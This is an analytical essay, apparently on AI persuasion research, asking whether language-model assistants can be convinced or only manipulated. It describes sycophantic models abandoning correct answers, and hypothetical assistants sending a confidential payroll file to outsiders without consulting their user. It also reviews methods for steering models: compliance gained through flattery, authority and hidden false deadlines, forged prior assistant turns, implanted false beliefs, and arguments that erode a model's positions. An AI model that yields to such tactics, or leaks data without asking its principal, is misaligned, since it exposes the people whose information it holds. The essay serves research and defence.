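The researchers call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour without requiring human experience. The experiment supports a version of this claim, since cues that sway people also swayed three models from competing companies, in the same direction each time. It is much less certain that the cues worked on models and people for similar reasons, and parts of the design make the numbers hard to generalise to other situations.

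First, the researchers picked substances from a middle band, where the models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, since a request that always fails or always succeeds leaves little room for one. But it means that 16 percentage points isn't an estimate of how much persuasion adds to an arbitrary harmful request. In terms of odds, the effect was

(0.513 / 0.487) ÷ (0.353 / 0.647) ≈ 1.9

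If persuasion raised the odds by the same factor for a request that a model grants 1% of the time, the model would still comply only about 1.9% of the time. Nobody knows whether the factor would be the same for requests that models refuse firmly. (Knowledge at Wharton writes that persuasion more than doubled the odds, but by the pooled rates they slightly less than doubled.)

The control prompts all requested recipes for the same six substances and contained no deliberate persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the wording around the question. That 38-point gap is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles. In the published example, the control for commitment contains only the question, and controls for that principle got compliance 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all had lower rates. If the example is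 typical, asking for the recipe outright worked better than using any of those four principles.

This doesn't invalidate the comparison within each pair, where praise did beat a similar sentence without praise. But it does suggest that the models were reacting to many features of the text, and the social ones may not be the most important. The same thing happened in the pilot's test of social proof. GPT-4o mini insulted the user 96% of the time after reading that 92% of other models had agreed to do so, but it also did so 90% of the time in the control, where the figure was 8%. Controls for the other principles produced insults in 2% to 32% of conversations, so something else in the social proof prompt caused nearly all of the increase.

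For the two principles with the largest effects, the persuasive prompts changed more than the tone. The commitment prompt began with an exchange in which the model had fully answered a related question. A person who has agreed to a small favour may grant a larger one to be consistent. For a language model, a simpler explanation is that one helpful answer makes another more likely, as in jailbreaks that get a model to start by agreeing. Researchers could separate these explanations by attributing the earlier answer to somebody else and checking whether it has the same effect.

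*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports three studies of eight models on moral questions. A fabricated preference, introduced by a single word, could commit a model to a position it had never taken on its own. The paper concludes that the models anchored on their stated history and not on any underlying belief. People also stick to positions for poor reasons, but they can usually remember whether they took them. An outsider who can write text that looks like the assistant's earlier messages could perhaps commit it to a position it never took.

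For unity and authority, the published prompts cast the model as a chemistry student in a fictional scene. A stranger asks the question in the control, and a sister or a famous scientist asks it in the persuasive version. In a story a student would probably answer her sister, so the model may just have continued the story plausibly. Who is asking is also weak evidence about the risk, since an unknown woman who walks up and asks how to make a controlled drug is rather suspicious. The model might therefore have responded to a family bond, to the conventions of fiction, or to a slightly better reason for trusting the person, and the rates don't distinguish these explanations.

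Reciprocity offers a cleaner comparison. In both versions of the published example, the user gives the model instructions for a related substance, and only the effort the user put into them differs. Compliance rose by 7 points when the user had made more effort. The effect is small but hard to explain except as a response to a social cue.

#### When the model notices

In the conversations with praise, the models' written reasoning occasionally included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models which detect a tactic tend to "rebel" against it, and that compliance then falls sharply. For time pressure to work, the researchers had to mention an approaching restart among dull technical details, so that it didn't look like an attempt to hurry the model.

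This fits the hidden-influence account of manipulation better than anything in Case 4, where the outsider is open about his hurry. A model that answers quickly because it believes a false countdown to its own shutdown has been deceived as well as pressured. The scarcity result therefore combines deception and pressure, which are separate in the payroll cases.

The researchers point out that noticing a tactic and resisting it is a fairly human reaction, but we would also expect it from safety training that teaches models to recognise manipulation. An assistant that had learned to distrust flattery might resist Case 4 and still be open to the same influence in a form it didn't recognise.

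#### The explanation from training

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models. The most plausible explanation they offer is that models learn to predict text in which people constantly defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers, and so learn these patterns themselves. Human feedback then rewards answers that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen these patterns.

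Meincke and Shapiro mention a result that supports the first half of this. A model was more likely to comply when told that people in a survey favoured an action, but not when told that AIs in a survey did. Social proof in humans depends on what comparable others do, and for a model those would seem to be other AIs. The models apparently reproduced a pattern about people without adjusting it to their own position.

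This account leaves open how much of the effect comes from the text and how much from the feedback. Researchers could find out by testing the same model before and after the feedback stage. It is also unclear what changes inside the model. A cue might make the request seem less harmful, make the user seem more trustworthy, or weaken refusal without changing either assessment. The last is a real possibility, given the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

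The researchers also suggest that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because reasoning models still showed it. But all three models had reasoning switched on throughout, and the pilot used a different model and partly different requests. Without tests of the same models with reasoning switched off, we can't tell what reasoning contributed.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on real online exchanges in which someone had stated a view and received a reply. The models judged whether each reply would change the person's view, and their judgements agreed only slightly with the human labels. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive. Judging an argument isn't the same as being persuaded by it, but the results are a reason for caution, because a model can copy people's general tendency to defer to experts without responding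 to particular appeals as people do.

### Giving up correct answers

The Wharton studies measured whether models would do something they were supposed to refuse. More research has tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects, a behavior called sycophancy. An advantage of these experiments is that each question has a right answer and the user's objection contains no evidence against it.

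*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when merely asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when users asserted something false. Even o3, a strong reasoning model for its time, gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested how the sentence before a user's push affects a model's response. They gave eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. The model first answered without pressure, and the user then pushed a wrong answer or a particular opinion three times, in wording that was the same across conditions. Before the push, the user either added nothing or added a sentence that contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, or expressed joy or despair.

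Models adopted the user's answer most often when the user simply repeated it. By the last turn, they had done so in 15.0% of these conversations, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacy and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal. In 84.0% of the conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer, it first did so right after the first push.

The kind of question mattered more than which AI model was tested, and far more than the type of pressure. Models adopted wrong answers about well-known facts only 1.3% of the time, but they endorsed the user's personal choice in 77.0% of conversations. In a statistical model of all the results, fit was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the kind of question reduced it by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the AI model and 0.009 for the type of pressure.

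To see why, the researchers used logic puzzles in which a set of clues determines, for instance, who owns which pet. They defined the cost of checking a claim as

C(claim) ≈ the smallest number of clues that together rule the claim out

For each puzzle, a computer program worked out how many clues it took to refute the user's answer. Models adopted that answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it, and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16 clues.

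Much of this giving in happened on puzzles the model couldn't reliably solve. Yang and colleagues judged which puzzles each model could solve from its answers in other conversations, where it faced no pressure. Models gave in 3.5% of the time on hard puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on hard puzzles they couldn't. When two of the models could reason without limit, they solved nearly all the puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer to any reasoning question.

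Psychologists distinguish between taking someone's view as information and going along with him to be accepted. Following a confident user on a puzzle that one can't solve looks like the first, and it isn't necessarily a fault. If users are right more often than the model on hard questions, deferring to them will improve its answers. The experiment couldn't show this benefit because the user was always wrong. Suppose a model is right at first with probability *a*, gives up a right answer under challenge with probability *c*, and corrects a wrong one with probability *r*. Challenging it then helps overall if

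(1 − a) · r > a · c

For pushback to improve its accuracy, a model that starts out right 80% of the time would have to correct its errors more than four times as readily as it abandons its correct answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that models with enough room to reason respond to pushback more by correcting errors than by abandoning correct answers, while models that have to answer briefly seem to have a general tendency to change their answer, whether it was right or wrong.

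The finding that wording hardly matters comes only from scripted English conversations without a system prompt, and repetition alone may have had such a strong effect that the extra sentence could add little. The type of pressure clearly mattered in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text. Authority worked better than social pressure at first, but social pressure worked better when the pressure continued over several turns.

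The results don't contradict the Wharton study either. A model can work out that an answer to a puzzle is wrong, but it can't calculate whether to help a particular user with a particular chemical. That depends on its trained tendency to refuse, which in the middle band doesn't settle the response either way. Yang and colleagues found similar variation on questions that only training could settle. On contested policy questions, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position 0.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 51.4%.

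#### Answers that change without the reasoning

If an argument had changed a model's answer, we would expect its reasoning to change too. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested this on Qwen3-32B, a public model whose reasoning users can switch on and off. They asked it a question and then challenged it eight times with doubts, emotional appeals, claims about experts and wrong suggestions. Whenever its answer first changed from correct to wrong, they checked the conclusion of its written reasoning.

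When the model first changed its answer to a general-knowledge question with reasoning on, its reasoning still supported the correct option 50.7% of the time. In one example, the user only asked whether the model was sure. The model worked through an anatomy question again, concluded that the answer was C, and then told the user D. With reasoning off, the text before the answer supported the correct option only 12.8% of the time, but the model gave in on 30.1% of questions, compared with 12.0% with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore made the model more stable, but many of the times it still gave in, its reasoning didn't support the new answer.

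This is the closest match in the experiments to Noggle's idea of pressure as acting against one's better judgement. The match is imperfect because a written chain of thought may not be the process that produces the answer. A second model that read the reasoning also found some of it too ambiguous to classify. The evidence from models other than Qwen is limited, with between 9 and 21 changed answers for each. Still, when a model's reasoning concludes that the answer is C but it answers D, it is hard to argue that the user persuaded it of D.

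For Case 4, this suggests that the outsider's tone matters less than whether the assistant can check what he is entitled to. If it knows that payroll data must stay inside the firm and that he doesn't work there, his tone will probably have little effect. If it doesn't know, it may follow the only person who sounds certain, as it might with an unsolved puzzle. His most effective sentence could then be the one about having no time, because it discourages the assistant from asking the woman, which would settle the matter.

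The outsider might do better with a philosophical argument than with social pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) challenged models on five propositions that seemed fundamental to their other commitments. Newer flagship models often stood up well to social pressure, and some failed the task rather than abandon the proposition. But they gave way to arguments about whether they can know things at all, which stressed that everything they know comes from training. Models counted as giving way if they suspended judgement or accepted the opposite view. A model that resists flattery could still send the payroll file to someone who offers it an argument it can't answer, as the outsider does in Case 5.

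## What it takes to be convinced

The argument in Case 5 might get the assistant to send the payroll file without convincing it of anything, just as flattery or a meaningless string might. Determining whether the assistant was convinced requires a more exact account of what being convinced involves, and it helps to start with how a person is convinced.

### Four conditions

Suppose a mechanic measures the brake pads on a woman's car, shows her the reading and tells her they are nearly worn out. She pays for new ones.

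He has convinced her only if she accepts his claim, a condition we can call acceptance. If she thinks the pads are fine but pays because she is late and wants her car back, he has made a sale without convincing her.

The reasons condition is that she also has to accept the claim because of the reasons he offers. If she ignores the reading and believes him because he has a deep, calm voice, his evidence has no effect on her belief. She would have believed him just as readily if he had shown her the reading from somebody else's car.

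Her acceptance should also show in other things she says and does, a condition we can call spread. If the garage had no pads in stock, she would drive home slowly and warn her brother, who sometimes borrows the car. If she tells everyone the pads are worn out but then lends him the car for a trip through the mountains, we would start to wonder whether she believes it.

Finally, a good rebuttal would change her mind. Suppose her brother notices that the mechanic used the wrong scale on the gauge and that the pads are nearly new. If the reading convinced her, she should now drop her belief. If she keeps it, it probably had some other basis. This last condition, correction, doesn't require her to give way to every objection, and a belief she dropped just because someone asked "Are you sure?" wouldn't have been based on the reading either.

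People who were convinced in the morning can be too proud to back down by the evening, so correction has to apply at the time they act. Some philosophers might prefer to treat spread and correction as evidence that someone is convinced rather than as part of what being convinced means, but the tests would be the same.

None of these conditions requires the reasons to be good. The mechanic's reading was wrong but could still have convinced her, which is why Case 5 is a serious candidate.

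### Can a model accept a claim?

Philosophers disagree about whether mental states such as beliefs help explain what language models do. Dung and Thormann (2026) call those who think these states help "inflationists".

One way to be an inflationist is to require very little for something to count as a belief. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour, across many situations, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We don't need to find anything further inside it. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, we can assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then work out what a sensible player would do, without tracing its circuits. We predict each other's behaviour in much the same way, and people were good at it long before anyone could look inside a brain.

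On this view, the assistant in Case 3 accepts that the finance director needs the file if describing the assistant that way correctly predicts what it would tell the woman about the message, which other files it would send him, and what news would make it stop. The same standard counts against belief when a model agrees with whoever spoke last, because its answers are easier to predict from that habit than from any opinion we might attribute to it.

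In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets him discuss such states without first settling whether they are real beliefs. He attributes them to an entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model as a whole. If he is right, an outsider could convince the assistant handling today's mail, but the outsider's argument would not carry over to another conversation with the same model.

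#### Looking inside

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. We can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose which one to bet a dollar on. A model can't spend the dollar, and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal marker of truth that the model uses to choose what it writes. A candidate marker resembles belief more closely the better it meets four standards.

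- Accuracy: on well-settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, the marker mostly gives the right one.
- Coherence: it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and a sentence and its negation as opposites.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model relies on it, so that changing the marker changes what the model does.

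A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found a marker of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier probe that identified true statements more than 80% of the time. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently found something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. The direction that separates true from false can also differ even between closely related kinds of statement, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no marker that meets the standards, in which case they think it would be much less useful to speak of beliefs.

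They reject one popular argument for that conclusion, that a model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Training rewards predicting words, but a model may do this partly by keeping track of what is true. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and we still ended up with many true beliefs.

Their doubts about behavioural evidence were more persuasive in 2024, when most models only produced text. An agent that sends files and buys things gives us more behaviour to judge. Internal evidence is still valuable where behaviour is ambiguous. In Case 5, a researcher could check whether the marker for "sending this file will protect the staff" moves towards true as the assistant reads the argument, and whether moving it back stops the assistant from sending the file.

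#### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to look for the model's own beliefs. A model continues text, and when the text is a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model plays the assistant. This character can have beliefs in the way characters in a play do. On this account, an outsider's good argument convinces the character, because a helpful assistant would find it convincing.

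They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a model without private notes doesn't pick one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A model that had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

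The account explains, among other things, why one model can defend opposite opinions in two conversations. It also provides a test, because an agent that is making things up gives varied answers when someone regenerates its reply many times, while one playing an honest but mistaken character keeps giving roughly the same answer. We could rerun the assistant in Case 5 from the moment it has read the e-mail. If it sent the file every time but gave a different justification on each run, the outsider's argument was probably not why it sent the file.

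Shanahan and his coauthors were mainly describing models before the training that turns them into assistants, and they say it is unclear how well their account fits models after that training. They also warn that role-played actions have real consequences once an agent can use e-mail or a bank account. The employees' bank details would be just as exposed if only a character the model was playing had been convinced.

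Role-play is a bigger problem for experiments. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger and newer models generally found most of the scenarios in one deception test quite unconvincing. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional may go along with a claim because the story requires it, and might behave differently with a real payroll file.

Dennett's undemanding notion of acceptance is enough to make the four conditions testable in the payroll cases. Readers who prefer the role-play account can take "the assistant" to name the character.

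### How deep induced beliefs go

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared several methods on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One method used the most effective of 20 system prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. Another trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

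They then tested whether the models used the false facts in tasks that didn't ask about them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Both the prompted and the trained models used all but the most outrageous false facts. This is good evidence that false facts can spread to other tasks from a prompt as well as from training.

Prompted models often gave up the false fact when the researchers told them to reason from first principles or had a second model argue against it for four turns. Trained models mostly stuck to it under the same challenges, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model with details from the invented documents. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models had never really believed what they were told.

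Despite this result, an outsider who can give an assistant text but can't retrain it may still be able to convince it. The researchers were testing whether an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, which should survive a debate. But in these debates the opponent was right and pointed out real contradictions, and a model that can be corrected should give way to such objections. A trained model that answered them with invented details was harder to dissuade, but it wasn't better convinced. Most of the implanted facts also contradicted what the model had already learned, whereas nothing in an assistant's training would contradict a true statement about last month's wages.

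Even training didn't always produce a consistent view. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false facts as true, whether the model got them from a prompt or from training. Stricter probes, built to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, could tell the two apart except for the most plausible trained-in facts. Slocum and colleagues caution that telling them apart doesn't prove disbelief, since a probe may pick up some oddity of the invented documents.

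#### Going along with the prompt

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), describes an attempt to train a single model that believes whatever appears in a marked slot in its prompt. The results from before this training are more useful here. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the original model went along with the statement in the slot in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8% of responses. After training on documents about 10,000 different facts, the share of answers that used a new false fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions.

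Sutradhar and Roger count any mention of the prompt as a failure, because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. That is too strict for our purposes, since the driver can be fully convinced about her brakes and still say that the mechanic told her.

They also examined the models' hidden states with a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state midway through a model into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the slot held a false fact than when it was empty. In the trained model, the readings for false and true facts were about the same. The original model was processing answers that the trained model had written, so this doesn't show what happens when the original model writes its own answer that complies with a falsehood, though readings taken while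 it processed only the prompt were similar. The results do suggest that a model can have a statement in its prompt, and perhaps act on it, while still representing it internally as untrue, which would be compliance without acceptance.

In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact and never mentioning the slot. They acknowledge that this may only have taught it to keep quiet about its source. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model believes something, particularly when training has targeted the behaviour used as evidence.

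All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince of a falsehood, since they have more knowledge and may detect that the falsehood conflicts with it.

#### Opinions that move

Whether cakes bake at 450°F is a matter of fact. Case 5 is closer to a moral question, and Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested those as well. They asked models about moral dilemmas and risky requests, exposed them to further text, and asked again. A shift is a change from

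P(answer | question) to P(answer | question, added text)

and they measured actions in the same way, by giving the model a task in which each available choice implied a position.

After ten rounds in which another model tried to persuade it with relevant information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases and its actions in 43.3%. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated positions, at 40.0% and 24.9%. So an outsider might get the assistant to agree with him without getting the file, or get the file from an assistant that still says it disagrees. Spread requires the answer and the action to change together on the same question, and these overall rates don't show how often that happened.

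The persuader's method (offering facts, appealing to empathy or citing respected figures) somewhat affected GPT-5's stated positions, but had no detectable effect on either model's actions. Stated positions moved early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on.

Geng and colleagues came closest to testing the reasons condition. They had Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read political books and then answer ten survey questions, and they blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question to see whether the models' opinions still shifted. After reading conservative works, Grok 4 shifted on 83.3% to 90.0% of the questions, no matter how many sentences were blanked out, up to 200. They infer that a book's overall framing matters more than the specific information in it.

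But 50 or more of the most relevant sentences on their own moved Grok 4 just as much, by 86.7% to 90.0%. A long political book makes its case repeatedly, so either part of the text may have contained enough reasons. The relevant sentences were also chosen by similarity of topic, which can miss a general argument that never mentions the question.

Every shift in opinion was measured immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long these opinions last. A new conversation starts without them unless a memory tool carries something over.

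### The case against

These experiments leave room for a model to accept a claim. A separate argument concludes that the targets of some attacks were not convinced, whatever they accepted:

1. A system is convinced of a claim only if its acceptance depends on the quality of the reasons offered.
2. Some attacks succeed about equally often whatever the quality of the reasons they offer.
3. So the targets of those attacks were not convinced.

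Quality here means quality as the target can judge it. The driver was convinced by a bad reading, but would not have believed a sufficiently silly one. The evidence for the second premise is Ye and colleagues' finding that forged reasoning works about as well with absurd justifications as with plausible ones.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A customer who buys a product because of a salesman's sound argument has been convinced, even if he would have drugged her into buying it had the argument failed. Similarly, the content of a plausible forgery could have convinced a model in some runs, even if the style would have had the same effect had the content failed. But then the content should have kept working when the researchers changed the style, and mostly it didn't. That makes it unlikely that the style was only a backup, unless the rewording also weakened the argument.

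#### People are swayed by surfaces too

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished a central route to persuasion, where people think about the arguments, from a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as who is speaking. In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, they had students hear a proposal for a new final-year exam. When the exam would affect the students, strong arguments persuaded them much better than weak ones. When it would not begin for ten years, the source's expertise mattered more.

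The experiment gives us a reason to distinguish people who are convinced from people who follow surface cues. The argument convinced the students who had a stake in the exam, while the speaker's credentials swayed the others. We can apply the same distinction to models, since it seems unfair to hold them to a higher standard than people. Meincke and colleagues found that social cues raise models' compliance. But models rarely adopt a wrong answer to a puzzle when a single clue refutes it, so a model may be open to being convinced on one occasion and merely swayed on another.

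#### Trusting a source is a reason

If a patient takes a pill on her doctor's word, we would still say the doctor convinced her that it will help, even though she hasn't assessed the chemistry. Forged reasoning may convince an AI system in a similar way. If you found a note in your own handwriting saying that you had already turned off the gas, you would sensibly believe it without checking the gas or assessing the note's argument, even if somebody had forged it.

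This objection is partly right. A model that mistakes a forged passage for its own reasoning may accept the conclusion because it trusts the apparent source. But the attacker's justification didn't convince it, since any other justification would have worked as well. Trust in a source counts as a reason only if it would change when you learned something relevant about the source. If you learned that a neighbour had written the note, you would go and check the gas. Gemma 4 31B failed a comparable test when it correctly attributed a planted order to a tool but obeyed the order anyway.

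#### One kind of attack

The evidence for the second premise comes from experiments with forged reasoning, mostly on OpenAI's models. This evidence can't support a claim about manipulated models in general, but the argument includes no such claim. The argument easily applies to Case 1, because a meaningless string offers no reasons whose quality could matter. It can't be applied to Case 5 until somebody varies the quality of a real argument and counts how often the file is sent.

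### The case for

Suppose an agent cites a false premise from an e-mail as its reason for acting, acts consistently on that premise, and stops as soon as someone corrects the premise. Anyone can then predict correctly what the agent will do next by treating it like a convinced colleague. These predictions would be just as accurate whether or not the agent has an inner state that deserves to be called belief, so it has been convinced in the only sense that matters for prediction.

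This is a good argument against demanding proof of inner belief. It is also useful to the firm, because it implies that checking facts would protect such an agent better than filtering out suspicious wording.

Behaviour can be misleading evidence of whether a model is convinced. A model may cite a premise that had little to do with its action, as when Qwen3-32B reasoned to one answer and gave another. Models also back down when a user merely expresses doubt, so stopping after a correction is weak evidence of what the agent believed, unless it would have carried on after an objection that gave no reason.

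Prediction also includes how an agent will respond to e-mails that nobody has sent yet. Two agents could cite the same premise, act on it and stop when corrected, even though one would have acted on any premise in the right format and the other only on a reasonably good one. A firm would want to know which agent it had. The reasons condition therefore matters for prediction too, and this argument is no reason to drop it.

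### The first five cases

The table applies the conditions to the cases in which an outsider steers the assistant. Most entries are judgements based on related experiments, since nobody has tested these exact cases.

| Case | Acceptance | Reasons | Spread | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meaningless string | Probably not | No, it offers none | Probably not | Nothing to rebut |
| 2. Order posing as the user's | Probably, about who gave the order | No, it only claims a source | Some evidence | Doubtful |
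| 3. Forged message from the director | Probably, about what he needs | Probably, if his apparent request counts as a reason | Doubtful | Likely but untested |
| 4. Tone, praise and urgency | Doubtful | Mostly not, apart from the false deadline | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 5. Flawed argument | Possible | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In Case 2, the evidence of spread is that models named the wrong source after an attack succeeded. To test correction, a researcher could show the assistant the mail service's record of the true sender just before it acts. If the assistant still sent the file, the attack no longer depended on its mistake about the source.

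For Case 3, the researcher could keep the forged message and change only the name, from the finance director to a temporary worker in the warehouse. If the assistant sent the file just as often, the director's apparent need was not its reason. Spread is doubtful because models often act on notices they have rated as untrustworthy. The researcher could check whether the assistant tells the woman, in its summary of the day's mail, that the director asked for the payroll file.

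The deadline in Case 4 is the only part of the e-mail that resembles a reason. Replacing it with a statement that there is no hurry, while keeping the commanding tone and the praise, would show how much the deadline affects the rate. If the rate stayed the same, the outsider would have influenced the assistant without convincing it of anything.

### Case 5 in detail

Suppose the firm paid several employees late last month because their bank details were out of date, and another late payment would leave some of them unable to pay their rent. The outsider points this out and adds that comparing the payroll file with the bank's records would catch the errors. He is right about both. He concludes that the assistant should send him the file today so that he can compare them. Someone should make the comparison, but it doesn't follow that he should, because the firm's own bank could do it without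 exposing anybody's salary.

Once the assistant has read the e-mail, a researcher can copy the conversation and continue each copy differently, which a psychologist cannot do with people. This matters because questions can change behaviour. Models that first had to rate a notice's credibility acted more carefully afterwards. The researcher can therefore ask one copy about the argument and let another decide what to do with the file without being questioned.

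To test acceptance, she could ask one copy a neutral question about what would best protect the staff from another late payment. If it recommends sending the file to the outsider in most reruns and under different wordings, it accepts his conclusion in Dennett's sense. If it recommends calling the bank while the undisturbed copies send the file, those copies are probably acting on something other than his conclusion.

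The reasons condition needs different versions of the e-mail. In one, the bad inference becomes obviously bad, so that the outsider should have the file because he happens to live near the office. In another, the argument stays the same but the style is flat and plain. Two differences then measure what the assistant responds to:

Q = P(sends file | original argument) − P(sends file | obviously bad argument)

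S = P(sends file | original style) − P(sends file | plain style)

If the argument convinces the assistant, Q should be large and S small. If Q is small and S large, Case 5 would belong with forged reasoning. Both could also be substantial, which would mean that the argument and its style each contributed. With 400 runs of each version and success rates near 50%, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points.

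Spread is easy to observe in this case. An assistant that accepts that employees may miss their rent has an obvious reason to tell the woman. If it sends the file and tells her only that it has dealt with the mail, either it was following an instruction to be brief or the risk to the employees had little influence on what it did.

To test how the assistant responds to correction, the researcher could tell one copy, before it sends anything, that the bank can make the comparison itself. The researcher would give a second copy an irrelevant objection of the same length and ask a third only whether it is sure. A convinced assistant should stop after the point about the bank and mostly carry on after the other two. An assistant that stops in all three cases is deferring to whoever objects, and if it never stops, it wasn't relying on the argument by that point.

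Existing research leaves open the possibility that AI systems can be convinced. Newer models that withstood social pressure gave way to philosophical arguments, and giving GPT-5 information changed its stated positions more than any other method of persuasion tested. But neither study compared good arguments with bad ones in the same style, so the models could have been following anything that sounds like an argument.

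Even an assistant that passed all these tests would have made a further mistake by sending the file without asking the woman, who was available. It could be convinced that sending the file would help the staff and still recognise that the decision was hers.

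## Choosing harm and being steered into it

In Case 6, the assistant sends the payroll file to a software supplier who never asked for it, because that is the quickest way to close his ticket. Sending the file looks more like a choice than obeying a forged order does. But an assistant that obeys a forged order also has a purpose, so having one can't be the whole difference.

### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test on a machine without first deciding whether it has a mind. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would have been just as good for it, had that action guaranteed the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason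 to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to light the fire if a falling tree were certain to crush the car anyway.

Slightly simplified, an agent intends outcome O if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with O as it would be under π]

Here π is what the agent does, π′ is something else it could have done, and U measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. E is the average over possible outcomes. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy the inequality. Someone who gives to charity partly to help people and partly for the tax deduction intends both, even if neither would have been enough alone. The extra condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, from her aims.

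Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing the ticket is worth 10 to the assistant in Case 6 and exposing the employees' details is worth -3. The second value is negative because the assistant did note that the file was confidential.

| What happens | Value to the assistant |
|---|---|
| It sends the file | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| It waits, and the ticket stays open | 0 |
| It waits, but the ticket closes anyway | 10 |
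| It waits, but the supplier gets the file from somebody else and closes the ticket | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| It waits, the ticket stays open, and the details leak in some other way | −3 |

The assistant intended to close the ticket, because waiting would have been better than sending the file if the ticket were going to close anyway. It also intended the supplier to have the file, because this was its means of closing the ticket, and waiting would have been just as good if he had got the file from somebody else. It didn't intend to expose the employees' details, because a leak elsewhere wouldn't have helped close the ticket.

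This last result may seem too generous to the assistant, since giving the file to someone with no right to it is almost the same as exposing its contents. Ward and colleagues set out to capture what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. Like indirect intent, choosing harm as defined here doesn't require direct intent to harm anyone. It requires only that the assistant does the harmful act because the act serves a goal the assistant is pursuing.

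The test gives a similar answer for Case 2. If the assistant learned that the recipient already had the payroll file, it would have no reason to send it, so it intended him to have it. But it may not have intended to give the file to an outsider. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because intention depends on how the agent sees the situation. An assistant that believes the order came from the user has made a similar mistake about who is involved. A model that correctly identifies the source and obeys anyway doesn't have this excuse.

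Case 1 is probably different, because the outsider's search did not depend on what the tool call would achieve. If the assistant sends the file just as often after reading that the recipient already has it, the assistant wasn't trying to get the file to him.

#### Testing a language model

Nobody can directly observe the value of U in a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. The experimenter guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always does as well as it can and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They concede that it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

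They tried the test on GPT-4 by instructing it to make a user say "banana". The model hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", even though the goal came from its prompt. Because an intention can come entirely from somebody else's text, the test can't separate Case 2 from Case 6.

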